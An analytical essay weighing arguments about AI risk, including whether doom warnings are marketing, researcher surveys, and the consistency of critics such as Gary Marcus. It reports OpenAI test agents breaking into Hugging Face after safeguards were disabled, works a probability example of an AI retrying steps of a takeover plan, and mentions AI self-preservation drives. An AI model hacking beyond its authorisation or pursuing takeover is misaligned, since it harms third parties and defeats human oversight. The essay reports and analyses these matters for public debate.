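Marcus made the case in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that unreliable AI can be dangerous. He still thought that language models had little to do with AGI, and rapidly self-improving machines didn't seem imminent to him. In the near term, he worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that enormous numbers of people use and that have access to the outside world. He noted that one company had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software, even though the models tend to make things up. He argued that a person's power to do harm has usually depended less on intelligence than on access,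 and gave the example of "a single idiot with the nuclear codes", who could in principle destroy the world.

Better AI doesn't necessarily make this problem smaller. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 10,000, or 100 a day. If its developers make it ten times more reliable and people then give it 100 times as much work, it will make 1,000 serious mistakes a day. These figures are invented, but people do tend to hand more work to a tool as it improves. The later mistakes may also be worse if the tool has gained access to bank accounts or power stations.

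Marcus also worried about criminals. He cited a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which warned that language models would make online fraud faster, more convincing and much more widespread. Unreliability does little to hinder a fraudster, because a message that fools only one reader in 1,000 still fools 1,000 people if a million read it.

Marcus is more speculative about how this could lead to mass death. He suggested that terrorists with AI-written propaganda might help cause a nuclear war or the deliberate release of a disease worse than Covid-19. He said he had no idea how likely this was and conceded that it might not wipe out humanity.

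Since 2023, AI has become much more capable, but its reliability has not improved as much. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* refers to an example from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in took real ability and showed terrible judgement. Such systems are no longer "mediocre", but Marcus's point about access applies to them even more strongly.

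### Danger without general intelligence

Marcus stopped short of extinction, but the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger address it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They set superintelligence aside and ask what an AI technology would need to threaten human survival, and their answer is a property they call prepotence. A technology is prepotent if using it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try.

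A prepotent technology needn't be good at everything. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. The virus only has to copy itself and get past the immune system. An AI with similarly narrow abilities might be prepotent if it copied itself and consumed resources faster than people could respond. Skill at manipulating whole nations might also be enough, as might the ability to do science and engineering better than all human experts together.

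They then argue that most large changes to the Earth would be fatal. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. An unstoppable change that nobody had designed with human survival in mind would probably leave one of these needs unmet eventually.

A disaster can result from several systems interacting, even if no single system causes it. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms interacted and sent American share prices plunging within minutes. None of the programs was generally intelligent, and no firm had intended a crash. Critch and Krueger use this "flash crash" to suggest what might happen if algorithms interacted across much more of the economy.

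The argument succeeds in separating danger from general intelligence, but it supports Marcus's worry less than it first seems to. A deadly virus is extremely good at one thing, not mediocre, and the animal has no defence against it. The flash crash did involve mediocre systems, but share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, so it falls well short of prepotence. Critch and Krueger also wrote in 2020 that the AI of the time was too limited, and used for too few things, to threaten human survival.

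### Useless and harmful

Critics such as Bender and Hanna face a version of Andreessen's charge in reverse, since they say both that AI doesn't work and that it does great harm. Koçak and colleagues tested for contradictions of this kind by asking whether the same speaker could hold both conclusions. These critics easily can, because organisations often use tools that are bad at the job. If a hospital buys software to spot urgent cases and the software often misses them, patients suffer *because* it doesn't work.

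Podcast guests combined views like these fairly often. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for example, said the risks of current AI came more from poor reliability and human misuse than from overly capable systems. The study's models labelled his view as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about safety and reliability. Of the 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic, 174 combined different attitudes in this way.

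Newport's position is also consistent, because the harm he describes comes from trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the attempt succeeds. He denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build it, but he thinks their belief that they can makes them reckless. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

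Some combinations do fail the test. Nobody can consistently say that AI is useless and that it will replace most workers because it does their work better. A critic can avoid the contradiction by saying that employers will replace workers with AI that does the work *worse*, because it is cheaper or because they believed the vendor's claims. But that is a different prediction, and it is more plausible for a benefits office, whose users have nowhere else to go, than for a shop, which would probably lose customers to its rivals if it replaced good staff with bad software.

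"Useless" is also a poor description of systems that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Critics could more easily defend the claim that AI is too unreliable for particular jobs, which supports the same complaint about harm.

### From harm to takeover

In the formula for overall risk, Marcus's argument is a reason to raise *m*, the chance that lesser systems cause a catastrophe, but it does not bear on *s* or *h*. Fraud, failed hospital software and even a war that AI helped to start could all do terrible damage without leading to an AI takeover. Critch and Krueger describe something closer to takeover, but only because they add the condition that nobody can stop the system.

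A system that often fails is unlikely to complete a long plan in which every step must succeed. If a takeover required 100 steps in a row, and an AI had a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing them all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a good reason for someone who doubts current AI's abilities to worry less about takeover by today's systems than about the damage they do by accident.

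But the calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt. If the AI could notice each failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, its chance of completing each step would rise to 99.75% and its chance of completing all 100 steps to about 78%. So a sceptic who feels safe because AI is unreliable is also counting on people to notice a failed attempt and act before the next one succeeds.

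## Whether the warnings are marketing or a distraction

Anyone who thinks AI companies exaggerate what their products can do has a further reason to distrust warnings about superintelligence, because many of the warnings come from the same companies. Warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound very powerful, which could help these companies sell it. If the warnings are only marketing, a sceptic can dismiss them along with the companies' other claims, without taking a view on language models or on when superintelligence might arrive. A separate complaint is that the warnings, whatever their purpose, draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

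### What company staff said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training language models. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune (2026), the post had over 150 million views two days later.

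Coxon expected people to suspect that the warnings were marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Billy MacInnes's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* quotes the passage at length. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Two people still at Anthropic then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

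Many people thought Hubinger either had blundered or was helping to sell the company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

### How a warning could work as advertising

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, the technology scholar who sees people adopting AI in an ordinary way, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on a seller's hype and adds to it. The critic accepts all the seller's claims about a new technology's power and disputes only whether the results will be good. The audience may then remember only the claims about power. Vice later invited Vinsel onto a podcast to apply the idea to AI doom.

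James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes the fullest version of the charge in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a manoeuvre he calls "neither accidental nor benign". That role calls for enormous investment, light regulation and a few people making the decisions. It also excuses a company from the usual business tests, since nobody expects steady profits from the builder of humanity's last invention.

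Other critics make the weaker claim that sincere warnings can also work as marketing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but thinks such alarm might still become a kind of salesmanship. Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's word to the two men in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and also grants their good faith. Marcus grants it too in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but argues that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that investors add billions more every time somebody shouts that AI will kill everyone.

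O'Sullivan's charge is about what the speakers intend, while Marcus's is about what happens after they speak. Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it raises a company's share price.

### Whether they mean it

Companies are unlikely to have invented the danger to sell chatbots, because the idea is older than their products. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about it when there was little or no AI industry, and Bostrom published his book eight years before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies' main line of research, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

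In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball allows that the industry's warnings may be sincere. He thinks the industry took over old stories about intelligent machines, cultivated a myth of brilliant men making things nobody else can understand, and came to believe it. That may well describe some people in Silicon Valley. But the article's subtitle says the industry itself imposed the story, while Ball's list of earlier warnings includes some from Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling a chatbot.

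Coxon reports that the fear is expressed more strongly in private conversations than in public, which also counts against a deliberate campaign. If it were an act for investors, it ought to be stronger in public. His is only one account, though Hubinger and Marks largely agree with him. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

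Newport, who doubts that language models can become superintelligent, responds to the same statements in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of product, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He says the companies could drop these agents tomorrow with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Since they don't, he guesses that their motive is ideological, and that they believe such agents will bring about a superintelligence that either saves the world or destroys it. If he is right about the revenue, greed explains less of the companies' behaviour than people who call the warnings marketing assume.

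The companies' actions are harder to reconcile with their fears. When the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk in 2023, Marcus asked why anyone who believed in that risk was working on AI at all (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar complaint about policy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws on transparency first and binding rules later. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly mild transparency law, which is far too slow if the dangers he describes are as close as he thinks. MacInnes adds that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before release.

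The companies usually answer that less careful people will build the technology if they don't. This belief is convenient for them, but they may still hold it sincerely. Nor does building the technology prove that they doubt its dangers, since many people smoke despite being sure that smoking kills.

### What a motive can show

Suppose the critics are right and the companies profit from fear. Some simple probability shows how much this should change a listener's mind.

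Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning from an insider. If insiders like this one are four times as likely to warn when the danger is serious as when it isn't, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. But if the insider has a financial motive and would give the same warning in either case, the warning isn't evidence, and the listener should go back to 10%.

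But she has no reason to go below 10% unless insiders are more likely to warn when the danger isn't serious. This could happen, since a company with a disappointing product may have more reason to make dramatic claims. If such warnings were twice as likely when there was no serious danger, hearing one should lower her estimate to about 5%. None of the critics has shown that companies behave this way. Without that evidence, a motive is a reason to disregard the insider's warning, but it doesn't affect the other arguments for the danger.

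Sincerity doesn't show that a claim is true. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his 10% figure, which seemed to Ball to have no basis. Axios explains that inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. It isn't a measured failure rate like an aircraft's. Marcus accepts that staff can testify to what their colleagues think, but doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

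Agreement among the staff is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people choose whether to work there. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to join a company that depends on them, and employees who come to that view may leave. Those who remain can all be honest and still share an unusually high opinion of the technology. This selection may also partly explain why senior people worry more, although they may simply know more.

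Most of this discounting shouldn't apply to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for making its product safe. Sellers don't usually announce such a thing. The admission could drive away Anthropic's customers and invite regulation, and Hubinger is well placed to know whether it is true.

The argument for the danger has to be judged on its merits, and Seymour does try to answer it on those terms. He writes that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. In his view, it is a fixed function with no inner life, and researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its output. He thinks the warnings then mistakenly treat these goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

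This is a better objection than the one about salesmanship, but it proves less than he thinks. Stockfish has no inner life either, yet it has a goal in MIRI's sense. People need to know whether an AI system would keep working towards some result when they tried to stop it, and they could find out through experiments, whether or not the system has an inner life.

### Whether fear raises money

Fear of AI has led to investment at least once. Seymour recounts that when Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, they gave this fear as part of their reason. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative. So the fear is older than these companies, and without it they might not exist. That history undermines the idea that they made up the danger, but supports Marcus's view that talking about it has helped them.

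His claim that each new alarm brings in more billions is harder to support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing. They find no evidence that the talk caused the funding. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened other people at the same time.

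A company that attracts investors by frightening people may lose more from the laws that follow. Axios reported that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Some people think the companies want such laws. One reader of Newport's essay suggested that regulation would make it harder for anyone else to build complex models. Someone replied that the capital needed already makes entry so hard that regulation would add very little. The counterargument was that smaller start-ups would have to pay for a specialised legal department as well as computing power, and that legal expertise is harder to buy.

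Insiders can also profit from saying that AI will come *soon*, whether they expect it to be good or bad. O'Sullivan points out that since the mid-20th century, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks this timeframe is ideal for fundraising, because it is close enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for the forecast.

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety at MIRI, had made a similar complaint in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. It begins with an organisation that expects AGI within about 20 years and keeps many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that they would help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders cannot check a claim like that. Taylor's example shows that people can take the danger seriously enough to work on it and still think their colleagues have incentives to exaggerate how near AGI is.

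Her complaint still applies to Anthropic's internal research, since outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of it. It applies much less to the public results of 2026, because anyone can check a proof in Lean.

### Doubt can be useful to a company too

The tobacco and energy industries rarely exaggerated the dangers of what they sold. From the 1950s, tobacco companies faced growing evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. They could make regulation seem premature by persuading politicians and the public that scientists were still arguing about whether smoking was safe, without having to prove that it was. Fossil-fuel companies later used the same method on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was changing, while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

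AI companies could manufacture doubt about superintelligence. They are very large and have a lot to lose from regulation. Nobody can settle the question by experiment before a superintelligence exists, so the doubt could persist until then. Many people are already honestly sceptical, so a company could pay to spread their opinions without asking anyone to lie.

In 2018 there was little sign of an organised effort to discredit the idea of superintelligence. Nobody was running advertising campaigns against it, and most of the debate took place in academic journals. Of the 45 projects then trying to build AGI, only two dismissed concern about the risks. But the people who build a product and the people who publicise it can say different things, as they did at ExxonMobil.

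Academics can have their own motive for playing down grand predictions. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised AI research for failing to deliver what researchers had promised, and the British government cut funding for the field. Researchers who remember such episodes may want to protect their field's reputation.

Vinsel's idea has had support from inside the industry. In February 2023 LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, praised Vinsel's essay as excellent. Meta would benefit if people took the dangers of AI less seriously. But LeCun may have been right about the essay, and his employer is no more a reason to dismiss his view than Hubinger's employer is to dismiss Hubinger's.

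A company can even profit from fear and doubt at once, because it may want investors to think its technology will change everything and legislators to think the rules can wait. MacInnes quotes a Reuters report, published shortly before Coxon's resignation, that the biggest AI companies want less regulation worldwide, or else to shape the rules as governments write them.

### The distraction argument

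Ball's list of neglected problems includes fraud, sexual images of children, the copying of artists' work and fake videos that undermine elections. O'Sullivan adds warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, and the poorly paid people who look at violent material all day so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. Both think talk of extinction makes these problems seem small.

The warnings could be a distraction even if the danger of superintelligence is real, just as a warning about a real flood could distract a town from a fire. So the distraction argument is about priorities, and is not evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

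Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
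3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They mostly answer no. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives were prominent in other industries too, because they are rich and powerful. Companies also respond to present harms when those harms embarrass them. In February 2024, Google withdrew a tool that was producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on fake images and similar problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

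They also doubt the second premise, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Search figures and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They concede there may be some distraction. For example, removing prejudice from training data might be a priority for one kind of risk and useless against the other.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. By the reasoning above, that is a reason to check their evidence rather than reject it. Interest in present harms may have grown, but a rising search trend can't rule out that it would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

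Both sides also cite President Biden's executive order on AI. It covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, which Swoboda and colleagues count as evidence against the distraction claim. O'Sullivan agrees that it mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but says it kept its strongest obligations for the largest models and for future systems. An order can mention a problem without doing much about it, so his argument is stronger on this point. It still doesn't follow that politicians would have written stronger rules on discrimination if they had worried less about superintelligence.

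### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its immediate effects on society, and some read about its benefits. All of them then said how much various dangers worried them.

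People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but stayed just as worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the argument that such warnings distract ordinary readers from them. In every group, participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about extinction.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts strongly against the claim that doom talk makes the public forget everything else. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from months of news coverage, and people can say they are worried about two things without having to choose between them. Legislatures, newspapers and foundations do have to choose, because their time, front-page space and grant money are limited. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether warnings about doom affect those choices.

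Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it gives four of them to superintelligence, six are left for present harms. But if alarm about superintelligence persuades the committee to hold 15 hearings, and four are about superintelligence, 11 are left. Nobody seems to have measured which of these is closer to what happens. Similar evidence is missing for O'Sullivan's worry about research money. He shows that philanthropists have paid for a lot of work on superintelligence, but not that they would otherwise have paid for work on warehouses.

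### Who gets the blame

Ball also thinks the language of doom shifts responsibility from companies to their machines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the company didn't have proper security. She pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

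She is probably right about the security, but that doesn't make the agents' behaviour any less worrying. Somebody left a security gap, and the agents exploited it and attacked another company. People who fear takeover expect developers to make this kind of mistake with more capable systems. A journalist who reports only the company's negligence, or only that the AI went rogue, leaves out part of what happened.

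## Who holds both views, and how consistently

Byrnes and Ruthenis are sceptical of language models but fear the AI they expect to replace them. Finding out how common this combination is would require asking the same people about both views, and most surveys of AI researchers cover only one.

### What researchers say in surveys

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a narrow form of method doubt, because a member could hold it and still expect AGI soon from a modified approach, or fear AGI whenever it comes.

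The best-known survey about fear is by AI Impacts, a research group that questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will build AI that can outdo humans at everything. Answers to those questions estimate the conditional risk, *h*, but not *s*, the chance that such AI arrives, so even a possibility doubter could give a high number.

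A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the main answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own. AI Impacts isn't neutral, since it runs a rival survey, but a low response rate is a real weakness. The two results don't conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud.

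Two surveys from 2026 suggest widespread concern about AI. In one, the University of Queensland (2026) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked experts (272 of them, according to MIT Sloan) about 24 categories of AI risk. The experts judged five of these more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if people took practical precautions over the next five years. The categories include deliberate misuse and the centralisation of power, so a high figure need not mean fear of AI takeover. Sandle (2026) reported the other survey in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favour that because of job losses, and could do so whether or not she thinks language models will become AGI.

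*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to measuring both views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 rated their agreement with nine statements. Only 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated".

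Field's paper does not report how many people both doubted existing methods and were concerned, but its percentages set a minimum. If 73% did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI and 77% thought researchers should be concerned, the two groups must overlap by at least 73 + 77 − 100 = 50% of the sample. Counting as concerned only the 57% who did not agree that the risks are overstated lowers the minimum to 30%. Both figures include people who answered "neutral" and assume that roughly the same people rated each statement. Even so, the combination seems quite common among these researchers.

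A comparison of professions gives more support to the claim that the two views conflict. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers rated the statement that existing methods can produce AGI at 3.57 on average, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The safety researchers, who had the most confidence in current methods, were also by far the least likely to think the risks overstated. But there were at most ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

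Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. In one, people see AI as a tool without goals of its own that somebody can always switch off. In the other, they expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Opinions about existing methods belong to neither cluster. This suggests that fear depends more on what people think a very capable AI would be like than on who they think will build it or how.

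When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another answered that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. Both could be right, but only the first seems to think that the limits of the current approach settle anything about the risk.

The response rate was about 10%, so none of these percentages can represent the whole field. Field writes that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

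### Four combinations

The table places five well-known people by how highly they rate current AI and how much they fear an AI takeover. It also gives the date of the statement or article used to place each person.

| | High fear of takeover | Low fear of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High regard for current AI** | Yoshua Bengio (2024) | Arvind Narayanan (July 2026), Steven Pinker (November 2026) |
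| **Low regard for current AI** | Steven Byrnes (June 2026) | Yann LeCun (2023) |

Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. Field names him and Hinton among the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Their 2024 article in *Science* is titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which suggests that they do not think AI is stalling.

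People who worry about future AI don't necessarily fear the systems that exist now. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the letter that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today" and that dealing with it would require unprecedented measures.

Narayanan expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did and isn't very worried about a sudden loss of control. Pinker has doubted stories of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In November he criticised the blogger Scott Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander co-wrote a scenario in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and Pinker finds it hard to take seriously. He treats AI safety as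 a separate subject from AI doom. His place in the top row is less certain, and is based on Williams, who counts him among the sceptics who admit that AI is improving quickly. Pinker was already dismissing the danger four years before ChatGPT existed, so his opinion of language models can't explain much of his doubt about catastrophe.

Byrnes had little regard for the language models of 2023. He wrote then that he used GPT-4 only to find typos and unexplained jargon, and had not got much useful work out of it, though he said he might be bad at writing prompts. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" but stood by the rest of his essay, including his fear of future superintelligence.

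In 2023, LeCun put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%. He thinks language models will not become AGI, but he does expect superintelligence. He is calm about it because he thinks it will emerge gradually and that good systems will contain bad ones, so he could change his mind about language models without having more reason to be afraid.

A grid like this is too simple in another way. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes from public debate. One is the AI ethicist, who cares about present harms and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified. The other is the alignment researcher, who cares about extinction and thinks it is justified. These stereotypes leave out Byrnes, as well as anyone who is impressed by AI but worries mainly about discrimination.

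Bristow and colleagues think the two communities do differ in the probability they give to AI that nobody can control. They also differ in values. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethicists give priority to people already badly off. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in this debate and still disagree about what to work on. The grid also omits questions such as whether AI companies have too much power and whether it is safe to release models for anyone to download.

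Political scientists have found that conflicts get worse when opinions line up into two opposed sets, and that people who agree with each side about something, called "surprising validators", help the sides understand each other. For example, a sceptic who ignores a warning from Anthropic might listen to Byrnes, who thinks Anthropic's main product is the wrong technology.

### Four tests of consistency

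Whether someone's views are consistent depends on more than whether two of them clash. At least four things are worth checking:

1. **No contradiction.** The person doesn't hold two claims at the same time that can't both be true.
2. **Coherent probabilities.** The person's estimates obey the rules of probability when put together.
3. **Revision.** The person changes an estimate when something happens that the estimate made unlikely.
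4. **Fitting conduct.** The person acts roughly as someone with those beliefs and values would.

Two claims show that a person is inconsistent only if she holds them at the same time. A person who thought in 2023 that AGI was 50 years away, and now thinks it is ten years away, has changed her mind. Critics often call two quotations from different years a contradiction, when the speaker may have learned something in between. But the speaker should explain the change if nothing relevant happened between the two statements.

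Coherence is stricter. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 can't be higher than the chance by 2100, for example, and a total has to match the *s*, *h* and *m* it comes from. Some combinations of estimates are coherent but imply something that the forecaster may not have noticed. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecasts, which were 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On those figures, the task length would more than double in about eight months and then need at least three years to do it again. Somebody could believe that, but only by expecting a sharp slowdown almost at once. (The two medians may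 also belong to different experts.)

How much a doubter should revise her view depends on what it predicted. For example, she might have been 90% sure at the start of 2026 that language models would never become AGI. She might also have given an event like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 5% chance of happening that year if she was right, and a 25% chance if she was wrong. Because she thought the proof was five times as likely if she was wrong, it should cut her odds of being right from 9:1 to 9:5, or about 64%. If she had thought the proof equally likely either way, she could stay at 90%. Writing forecasts down in advance helps because it keeps her from deciding only afterwards that she had thought so.

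Conduct is the loosest of these tests, because people have many reasons for what they do, but it is still useful when acting on a belief means giving something up. Byrnes, for instance, keeps his ideas about what language models lack to himself for safety's sake, although he admits that they may be wrong. He gives up the chance to persuade anyone, which somebody who was only posing would have little reason to do. Unfortunately, nobody can check his ideas either.

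### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus is a good subject for these tests because he has commented on both questions for years and critics have accused him of changing sides. In March 2023 he publicly backed Hinton's concerns about AI and signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which surprised people so much that they speculated online about what he believed. Marcus replied that his beliefs had not changed. He still agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he was not worried about superintelligent machines in the immediate future, but he called it reasonable to worry already about losing control of later ones. He answered "I don't know, and you don't either" to the question of whether AI would kill everyone.

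In early June, CGTN reported an interview in which he said the threat of extinction might be overblown. He was not very concerned about it, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He had just declined to sign the one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction a global priority.

His two positions on the danger itself are consistent, although the change within ten weeks looks like a retreat. He had already said in March that his worries were not immediate and that humans might not literally be wiped out. Signing one document also did not commit him to the other. A person can want a pause because companies have poor control over their products, without believing that those products might cause human extinction.

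He is less consistent about which risks deserve attention. In March he wrote that criticising people for focusing on the "wrong risks" wasn't helping anybody, since there was enough risk to go around. In June, by the reporter's paraphrase, he made that kind of criticism himself, saying that society should concentrate on real dangers instead of far-fetched scenarios in which nobody survives. He may have changed his mind after watching the extinction statement dominate the news, which would be a fair reason.

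In December 2025 Marcus told an audience that language models were "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that nobody can really align these models, because they make things up even when told not to, and that the world needs "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem". He had already called them a dress rehearsal in the March 2023 essay, where he added that future technology might be even harder to control. So for nearly three years he had said that language models are not AGI and that they give people a chance to prepare for it. The comparison only makes sense for someone who takes AGI seriously, because a rehearsal implies a later performance.

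Then, on 10 September 2026, he published the post in which he accused the prophets of doom of enriching AI companies. Its full title is *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. The title doesn't contradict his "I don't know", which had no date attached, because he could be certain about 2030 and still have no idea about 2100.

The title is more questionable as a claim about probability. The Lindy rule gives about a 31% chance that something as important as the transformer appears within four years. If one such idea in five led to AGI, and AGI brought catastrophe half the time, the chance of catastrophe would be about 3%. People don't normally say that something with a 3% chance is "not going to" happen. Marcus could defend a much lower figure, since killing everyone is harder than causing a catastrophe and a new method would need time to mature, but he has not given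 one. In 2023 he mentioned 1% in a thought experiment, explained that it was not an estimate, and would say only that the real figure is "not 0%". Without an estimate from him, the coherence test can't show whether his views are consistent.

His record of revising his views is mixed. At the end of 2025 he argued that language models were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would. Eleven months later he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis amazing, then explained why it depended on an expert and on an unusually well-prepared field. The explanation is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had said beforehand that such a proof was likely and would not change his mind.

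Gary Marcus's conduct mostly fits his views. He signed the pause letter and has warned for years about companies' poor control of their systems. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and later sold it to Uber. He doesn't believe the technology is likely to kill everybody. Founding such a company would be awkward for someone who did, as he pointed out to others in 2023.

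### The worried side

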